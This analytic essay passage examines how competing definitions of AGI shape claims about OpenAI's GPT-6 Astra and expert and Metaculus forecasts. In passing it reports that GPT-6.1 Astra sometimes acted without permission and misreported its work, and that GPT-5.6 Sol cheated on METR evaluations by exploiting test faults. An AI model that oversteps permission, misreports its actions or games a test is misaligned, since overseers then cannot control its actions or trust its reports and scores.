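By contrast, OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition concerns what a machine can do for an employer, whatever abilities it uses. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She adds that the definition favours paid production over care and ethical judgement, and asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence at all.

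Wages for a task also fall when a machine can do it cheaply, and workers move to jobs the machine can't do. Most work in 1800 was farm work, and machines now outperform people at much of it, but nobody thinks combine harvesters brought us close to AGI. To test the charter's definition, we would need a fixed list of jobs from a particular year, and the charter doesn't include such a list.

OpenAI has published a test that comes fairly close. GDPval, from September 2025, compares AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Judges compare the work without knowing which is the model's. According to Infobae, GPT-4o won or tied 12.4% of the comparisons and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6%. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. That is "most" if we count ties and accept the tasks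 as representative of the work. But the tasks are complete and well specified, so GDPval doesn't test finding out what needs doing, which is much of a real job.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly used a different economic test, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. This would be easier to check than anything else discussed here. But it makes more sense as a way for the two companies to settle whether AGI has been reached under their contract than as a definition of general intelligence. A narrow program that everybody had to buy could earn that much, and a true AGI might not if rivals sold equally good ones for almost nothing.

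### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the briefing in The New Stack, in which Brockman acknowledged that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that no contract depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* also quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

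Altman seemed less interested. According to Information Age, he had recently told the *Sources* podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He had already told CNBC in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term".

Much of the excitement was about ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), more than double the previous record of 30.2%, and 99.9% with a second harness. Both harnesses let the model keep its notes, but the second also keeps its reasoning from one step to the next and summarises what has happened so far. Astra's effort setting also differed between the two runs. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers can't use the second harness, and that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average in the run that produced the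 headline score.

People remember their own reasoning while they play, so the second set-up may give a better idea of what Astra can do with software that suits it. The standard harness is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two doctoral researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that OpenAI had revised several published figures after the launch. They attributed the changes to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with small adjustments in search of the highest score.

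Even the higher score would not make Astra an AGI by ARC Prize's own standard. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra meaningful progress but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and he noted that the foundation had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

The claim that Astra is AGI is settled only if every admissible definition gives the same answer.

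| Definition | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Turing's game, for five minutes | Probably, since an older model has |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | No answer, because there is no pass mark |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Strong on one test, but again no pass mark |
| "Emerging" AGI | Yes, as ChatGPT did in 2023 |
| "Competent" AGI | Disputed, and nobody has agreed on the tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' 100% | Probably not, unless it can store long-term memories |
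| OpenAI's charter | Not shown |

Whether Astra is AGI is therefore unsettled. Brockman's wording was safer, because it can be "not unreasonable to feel" something that is true under only one definition, so it would be hard to name a result that could have contradicted him.

But he also guessed a date, and that claim holds up less well. He said that in a couple of years people would probably look back and place the creation of AGI at "about this time", and perhaps at this model. Earlier models had already met the definitions that Astra most clearly meets, so by those definitions AGI arrived years ago. By the strictest definitions, there is no evidence that it has arrived. September 2026 is the right date only under a definition in between, such as "Competent" AGI, and OpenAI did not show that Astra met that definition. According to Live Science, Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6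 Sol, on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

The charter's definition deserves the most attention because it is OpenAI's own standard. Tech Trenches points out that Astra's launch materials had results for many tests but none for GDPval, the company's own measure of valuable work. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, and a high score would have been weak evidence that it could do whole jobs. The charter also requires high autonomy. The Infobae column reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic, could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, but only tasks of about 70 minutes if it had to succeed four times in five. Few employers would let someone that unreliable do a day's work unsupervised. On 28 September, OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests it sometimes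 went ahead without asking permission and did not always report properly what it had done.

The columnist sorts uses of "AGI" by how far we could trust the machine: one that does well-defined tasks while we watch, one that we could leave to work alone as we would a trusted employee, and one that surpasses everybody. On this reading, Brockman probably meant the first. That interpretation is charitable and gives him a good case, but it is hard to reconcile with "highly autonomous".

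Johnson says that, on the public evidence, she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge by. Strictly, an unstable definition is a reason to call the claim unsettled, not to assert or deny it.

### "Super intelligence" in American law

President Trump signed the White House executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September, less than four weeks after Brockman's briefing. It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), the order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not change any statute or place any duty on private companies.

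For now, the new term "super intelligence" means the same thing as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal law. That definition covers any machine-based system that can, for goals set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A program that recommends films meets this definition, so agencies must now call it super intelligence. In ordinary use, the term means AI well beyond human ability, and nobody has shown that any existing system meets that standard. Legislators can define a term however they like within a law, but this definition would not be acceptable elsewhere.

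The order also gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft legislation defining super intelligence and an assessment of whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. As of 4 December, there appeared to be no news report that the adviser had sent the draft or that anyone had published it. The adviser may well have sent it without announcing it, since the order does not require publication. Only Congress can change the definition in the statute.

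The campaign for the term "super intelligence" has been much louder. In October Trump posted that the White House regards people who say "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". In late November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. A binding rule would probably need a formal process and could face a free-speech challenge. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed an order the day after Trump signed his, telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

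### Who moved the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse doubters of changing the criteria, and doubters accuse AI companies of the same thing. Both sides have some evidence. According to Musser, researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, in chess, in Go and then in conversation, to keep the two apart. Lately the leading companies have been trying to erase that boundary.

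Changing a test of general intelligence after a machine passes it can be honest, as chess shows. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent and would not play only chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and could do nothing but play chess. The result showed that chess was a bad test of general intelligence, and fairness to machines was no reason to keep using it. Thermometer makers similarly revised their standard when they found that the boiling point of water depends on air pressure.

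It is less honest to keep adding requirements because one has already decided that no machine can qualify. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig suspected something similar in their 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They accepted that some people had reasonable doubts about the tests, but thought others were reluctant to accept that AGI had arrived because they were attached to a rival theory of AI, believed that humans must be special, or feared the economic consequences. Agüera y Arcas now adds that many people who say "AGI" are asking whether the machine has a soul, or mean superintelligence, which raises the requirement from matching people to surpassing them.

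One way to catch this is to ask whether a new requirement would exclude people too. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "AGI", says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Doing only what a person can do is no objection to a machine that is supposed to match humans. Lacking a creative spark might be, if he could say how to recognise the spark and show that most people have it. Bach's complaint about learning from too much data is stronger, because Chollet published the same standard in 2019, well before ChatGPT existed, so it wasn't devised to exclude ChatGPT.

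The companies' critics can point to Altman, who lowered his definition of AGI and later called the term irrelevant. The wording of OpenAI's charter stayed the same throughout, but the company's leaders stopped using it as the test when a lower one would have benefited them. Brockman's "spiritual concept" goes further than lowering the definition, since nothing could show that a machine had failed to meet it.

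Test makers also change their standards for practical reasons. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of GDPval, had replaced the human professional with an AI model as the reference point for its scale. This helps to distinguish the best models when they are close to the top of a scale, but it removes the comparison with people that those asking about AGI want.

Accusations like these are much easier to judge when someone has written down the standard in advance. Kamradt could show that he had not changed his mind about ARC-AGI-3, because he had said beforehand what a perfect score would not prove. But that alone would let ARC Prize publish one test after another without ever accepting a pass. Chollet had also set a standard for success in December 2024, saying that we will know AGI is here when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans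 and hard for AI.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail this test, because people would find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to the model can look for one. Finding one would show that Astra is not an AGI by Chollet's standard, but Agüera y Arcas could still call it general, because his definition allows a general machine to be bad at some things that children find easy.

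## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

When two people give different dates for AGI, they may disagree about how fast AI is improving, or they may mean different things by "AGI". We can estimate how much the definition matters because several organisations have asked similar people similar questions in different words.

### Every task or every occupation

In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts got survey answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and of "full automation of labour" by 2116.

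The definitions are very similar. The first is the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the second is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, AI Impacts told people to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

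An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left, so full automation of labour should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. The researchers put it 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so this is a difference between groups and not a contradiction in one person's answers, but the same gap has appeared in every survey:

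| Answers from | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about an AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Only about 10% of invited researchers replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

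Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Before answering the occupations question, people had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and name a job they thought would be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious than people considering "every task" in the abstract. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Finally, only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this could explain a 69-year gap only if people answering the occupations question expected a very long disruption.

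Some people may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and given the date when employers would actually replace everyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, makes this mistake when it says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, which the question ruled out. Language models drafted most of the review, so it is only weak evidence about how people read the question. To find out which explanation is right, AI Impacts could change one thing at a time, for example by asking one group about all occupations without the questions about surgeons and truck drivers.

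The dates also depend on the format of the question. AI Impacts asked half of its participants how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance of reaching the goal within 10, 20 and 40 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first format gave a 50% chance after 17 years and the second after 34, although someone with a settled opinion should answer both consistently. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight to get 2047. Both formats used the same definition, so forecasts can differ for reasons other than their definitions.

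*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers and finds the gap between tasks and occupations in the raw data. When people were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. Adamczewski recommends treating the questions as two ways of asking the same thing and combining the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

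His reason is that readers otherwise pick the date they like. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a figure for tasks or occupations. Six of those gave only the figure for tasks, and one gave both. So people who know the survey from other articles have probably heard the date for tasks, 2047, but not the one for occupations, 2116.

A combined date would make this kind of selection harder, but I'm not sure what it would be a forecast of. If the two questions mean different things, 2073 is not a forecast for either one, and if they mean the same thing, the researchers have no stable opinion to report. Adamczewski accepts in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable", but he thinks a useful summary still has to combine the answers.

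### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from the public and combines them. It has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about "general" AI, each with its own resolution criteria. A single system has to meet all the criteria for a question:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges who try to catch it out |
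| Knowledge and reasoning | Get 90% on sentences that require working out what a pronoun refers to, and match the 75th percentile of students in the SAT mathematics exam | Average 90% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Programming | Nothing | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level problems at the first attempt |
| Games and robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions written for people |

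On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. About 1,800 people had forecast the first and about 1,900 the second. The two groups probably overlap a good deal, so most of the four-year difference must come from the questions' criteria.

Each question resolves only when a system meets its hardest criterion. According to Sarma and colleagues, several models had scored over 86% on MMLU by 2024, so the later date probably depends mostly on the model car and the two-hour conversation. A machine that could replace every accountant and programmer would not count if it couldn't assemble the car. Someone must also run the tests, because a system counts only once it has been "devised, tested, and publicly announced". If a company builds a machine in 2027 that could pass, but nobody tests it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, 2027 would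 not count as the arrival date.

Sarma and colleagues think Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI. A forecasting site has to narrow the idea to something it can judge, and they expect a narrower target to be easier to reach, which would make the forecast dates earlier. That is likely in general, but a site can also add a requirement that other definitions leave out, as Metaculus did by requiring a system to assemble a model car.

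### A date that depends on two conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as an AI system that people can buy and that meets two standards:

- It outperforms the 90th percentile of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
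- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are for a demanding standard of skill. A system that was better than nine out of ten lawyers, engineers and accountants but only as good as the average translator would not meet it.

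The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and then gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 on the assumption that it does. To get the overall chance by 2050 we have to multiply:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which their answers would reach somewhere between 2050 and 2065. Writing that experts expect AGI in 2050 therefore puts their forecast several years too early. These figures are rough, since the median answers to different questions need not come from the same person.

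The panel forecast when more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it first exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 could still answer 2050 because they think their colleagues will take five years to accept it. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute previously corrected a report that had presented the result of a similar question as a plain probability. The average expert had expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI resembled a scenario of "rapid" progress. An expert could predict this even if they were sure that the 23% would be wrong.

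Stricter definitions do not always give later dates when different surveys are compared. AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence must do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The institute's AGI need not do physical work and can cost five times as much as a person. Although the institute's definition is less demanding in those respects, its experts chose 2050, while AI Impacts' researchers chose 2042. The AI Impacts researchers had also answered over a year earlier, and AI had improved a lot since. The institute's definition is stricter in other ways, since its AGI must be on sale and must convince the panel, and the two groups surveyed are also different. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to convert a date for one definition into a date for the other.

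### Using a measured quantity as the threshold

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by choosing a quantity that someone already measures. For AI agents the usual choice is METR's time horizon, which relates a model's success on software tasks to the time they take skilled people. METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *k* describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% give a *k* of roughly 0.6. On the same curve, it would have about a 40% chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 hours.

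eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model runs. A model might finish a 12-hour task in a few minutes.

To get a date from a trend in time horizons, a forecaster also has to decide how long a horizon is long enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could do all the programming at a company trying to build AGI. He cut the length of task he requires of an automated coder from three years of human work to one year in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which he wrote with Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead in April 2026.

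Lowering the threshold by a factor of three requires about 1.58 fewer doublings of the time horizon (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). At the update's estimated rate of one doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, the forecast date comes six or seven months earlier. At the slower rate of seven months per doubling that METR found for 2019 to 2025, it comes about eleven months earlier. These figures assume a steady trend, which Kokotajlo does not, so the effect on his forecast may be different.

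The new threshold was one of several reasons his date moved earlier. He was entitled to change it, since it is a judgement about how well a model must do on METR's tasks before it could replace a company's programmers, and people can learn more about that. But a reader who saw only the old and new dates might conclude that AI had improved faster than he expected, when part of the change came from the lower threshold.

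Even after a forecaster has chosen a threshold, people still have to decide how to score the model. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated, meaning that it exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods when it should have solved the task. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
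|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and each rule has an obvious fault. Counting an attempt as a failure because the model cheated may understate its ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the attempt out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

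The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 4 to 4.5 months, the choice of rule makes a difference equal to a year and a half of progress or more, well over twice the effect of Kokotajlo's change.

METR concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. This was a sensible way to judge whether the model was dangerous, but a forecaster who uses the trend to decide which of Sol's scores to believe can't then use that score as evidence that the trend has continued.

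### What people disagree about when the definition is fixed

Sarma and colleagues conclude that much apparent disagreement about AGI comes from different definitions and targets. They distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and when it changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. But Sarma and colleagues say definitions explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement, and that people in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions.

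People's forecasts vary widely even when they get the same definition and question format. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years gave a median answer of 50%. But Adamczewski shows that 15% of them gave 10% or less, and another 15% gave 95% or more.

The same thing happens with a different definition. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The poll was small, and its definition doesn't specify what counts as "a wide range" or "well-trained", so two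 researchers could agree about everything current systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. But the researchers also disagreed about how to reach AGI, with 52.4% saying it needed a fundamental breakthrough and 19.4% saying current methods were enough.

People asked a question in the same words may still be answering different questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with other Americans. Over half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work, compared with only 5% of US workers. But each person was answering about their own job, and Anthropic employs many programmers and no doubt very few manual workers. A better comparison is whether people expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, since that question was about the same event for everyone.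 91% of the staff and 39% of US adults expected this. The gap may exist because the staff know more about AI, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. The staff also have a financial interest in the company's success, and the company was surveying its own employees.

The most precise question comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked when a model would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Forecasters can answer this question without defining "general" or "intelligence", though METR's rule for cheating could still affect the result.

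All three groups expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be between 3 and 3.5 hours, and METR measured one of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts' figure was 3.4 hours, which is only about one and a quarter doublings short of eight. If they expect to reach eight hours in 2030, each doubling would take between two and three years, when recent ones have taken months. The public's answers imply more than seven years per doubling. Perhaps respondents expect progress to slow sharply soon, or perhaps they answered the two questions without comparing them.

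Sarma and colleagues identify three questions behind the remaining disagreements: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI or new ideas are needed, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly it will improve once it can do much of the research itself. The definition of AGI affects which of these questions matter for predicting its date. The speed at which businesses adopt AI is irrelevant if AGI only has to exist in a laboratory. But if AGI means a transformed economy, two people who agree completely about the technology may still give dates decades apart, because one expects hospitals, builders and governments to take that long to change how they work.

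## What asking for a step-by-step account reveals

People can argue about whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI without first agreeing on what AGI is, because the question is partly about method. Suppose a friend says he knows how to build a boat and sail it across the Atlantic. You don't need an exact definition of "boat" to ask what he will make the hull from, how he will steer at night and where he will get fresh water. If he has never thought about water, his plan is incomplete whether he intends to land in Brazil or Florida.

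Questions like these also work for AGI if they concern something it would need under every reasonable definition, as the obstacles used to test Conjecture's claim do. You could ask an AI company how its system will keep working on one job for a month. If the company says it will train the system on longer tasks, you can ask where the tasks will come from and who will mark an answer that takes a month to produce. You can often notice a missing step with only a rough idea of the goal, though you would need a fairly exact one to judge whether the list of steps is complete.

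Such questions can also surprise the person who has to answer them.

### Zips, bicycles and taxes

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand how things work much better than they do. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. After that they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, in which each step had to cause the next, and rated their understanding again.

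The first participants were 16 graduate students at Yale, and most of the later ones were undergraduates. After trying to write an explanation, people lowered their ratings by about one point on average. Ratings fell much less for facts such as national capitals, for film plots and for procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise says that adults judge their knowledge of these other things much more accurately.

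One likely reason is that people can quickly find out whether they know the capital of Hungary by trying to name it. But they can picture a zip, use it and name its parts, and they may mistake this for knowing how it works. They also rarely have to explain a zip to anyone, so they have few chances to find out that they can't.

Some of the fall in ratings may come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, people who rate their understanding of a can opener may be thinking about how to use it. Rozenblit and Keil's examples should have reduced this confusion but may not have removed it.

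Rozenblit and Keil relied on people's ratings of themselves. In *The science of cycology* (2006), Rebecca Lawson checked whether people were right. She asked them to add the frame, pedals and chain to an unfinished drawing of a bicycle, and then to pick the correct version from several pictures. Many made serious mistakes, such as running the chain around both wheels. Cycling experts and people who could see a real bicycle during the test made fewer mistakes, but still some. One participant said afterwards, "I think I know less than I thought." Lawson writes on the cycling website road.cc that she has also given the test to more than 200 students and parents at university open days.

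In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tried the same thing with public policies, such as a flat tax. People who explained step by step how a policy would work rated their understanding lower afterwards and took more moderate positions. People who only listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it showed neither change.

The finding that people say they understand a policy less after explaining it has held up better than the finding that their positions become more moderate. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports two repeats of one of the experiments, with 306 and 405 people, and one repeat of another, with 343. People again said they understood less after explaining a policy, but their positions did not become more moderate. According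 to FORRT, which keeps an online record of replications, Walker and colleagues found in 2023 that positions were more extreme when people had explained their understanding of a policy.

An executive who tries and fails to explain how to build AGI may be just as confident afterwards. Listeners will probably learn more from the attempt than the executive does.

### From zips to engineers

Expertise does not seem to protect people completely from the illusion. *Understanding, fast and shallow* mentions studies that found it in experts as well as novices. Keil suggests in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that professional scientists may not differ much from everyone else, whose explanations are coarse and full of gaps. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists share the illusion. That argument is based on experiments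 with ordinary people, though, so it doesn't tell us how large the illusion is among engineers at AI companies.

Engineers would probably perform differently from the participants in these experiments, who worked alone, from memory, in a short time. Engineers have code, drawings and colleagues, and they have to make things work. Someone who builds a bicycle with the chain around both wheels will discover the mistake when they try to turn a corner. But nobody gets that kind of correction for the last steps towards AGI, because nobody has tried them.

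Having colleagues can also add to a false sense of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know something because they could easily look it up. A chief executive may likewise feel he knows the answer to a question because he assumes somebody in the research department has found it, while the researchers assume another team is working on it.

The distinction between procedures and mechanisms is probably the most useful part of this research for judging AI companies. Running a large training job is mostly a procedure, so OpenAI's engineers can probably judge well whether they could run a larger one. Explaining why the larger model would acquire a lasting memory or better judgement requires understanding a mechanism, and people tend to overrate how well they understand mechanisms.

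A bad answer to "how will you build it?" is better evidence than a good one. Someone who can't explain a mechanism may still be able to produce the result, as a cyclist can balance without being able to explain how, but leaving out an important step does reveal a gap in their understanding. Someone who describes every step fluently may still be wrong, as the Dartmouth organisers were about their summer project. Rozenblit and Keil could give participants a correct explanation of the zip to read, but nobody has a correct explanation of AGI to check an answer against.

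### Why a detailed story sounds likelier than it is

A fluent answer may also persuade us too easily. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations.

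The second event can't be more likely than the first, since it requires the same suspension of relations plus an invasion. But the second group's estimates averaged 0.47%, against 0.14% for the first group. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few large guesses.) The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the story easier to believe.

Tversky and Kahneman published this in 1983 and called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example is a woman named Linda, who was concerned about discrimination as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Critics have replied that people may take "bank teller" in that list to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". That reading can't explain the answers about Poland, because neither group saw the other's question.

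Suppose a company now describes five steps to AGI, and you think each has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. Every step sounds likely, and it is tempting to conclude that the whole plan is likely too. The chance that all five work is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

so the plan will probably fail.

It doesn't follow that the company has only a 33% chance of building AGI, because it might get there another way. If it has a second, completely separate plan that is equally good, the chance that at least one succeeds is

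1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.55

Having a spare method for each step helps even more. If two independent methods each have an 80% chance of completing a step, the step fails only when both do, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The chance of completing all five steps is then 0.96⁵, or about 82%. The company has ten methods in both cases, but in the second it can combine them freely.

These gains depend on the methods failing for different reasons. If both plans would fail because the company can't get enough chips, or because language models can't learn on the job, the second plan adds very little.

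People can misuse this calculation to make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each. That made his overall chance about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown he is stronger than people thought, so his chance of surviving the next should rise. Similarly, a company that solves the first three problems on its list gives us reason to be more optimistic about the fourth.

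The possibility of alternative routes to AGI supports the claim that AGI is coming more than the claim that a company knows how to build it. If OpenAI's January 2025 plan fails and its researchers later find a different one that works, people who predicted AGI will have been right. But Altman's "we know how" will still have been wrong, unless he meant only that his company was good at finding new plans.

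### A trillion times more computing power

Kokotajlo, whose forecasts of an automated coder came up earlier, usefully tried to supply some methods in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). An "OOM" is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so twelve of them make a factor of a trillion. He had spent months studying a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, based on how much computing power it might take to train an AI that would transform the world. He found that they disagreed most about that amount, and wrote the post to draw attention to it.

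He asked readers to imagine that researchers had only the ideas of 2020 but a trillion times more computing power. He then asked what they could build, and how likely it was to include transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The second question is a good way of asking whether AGI can be built without new insights. Someone who thinks it can't should give a low probability, because the researchers have only the ideas of 2020.

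Kokotajlo described several designs to make the first question concrete. One was a much larger version of a game-playing program, trained on text and a huge library of video games. Another would imitate evolution by letting simulated creatures with artificial brains compete. A third would start from incomplete scans of a real brain and search for ways to fill in the missing details. He didn't have to say which would count as AGI, since it was enough that some might be powerful.

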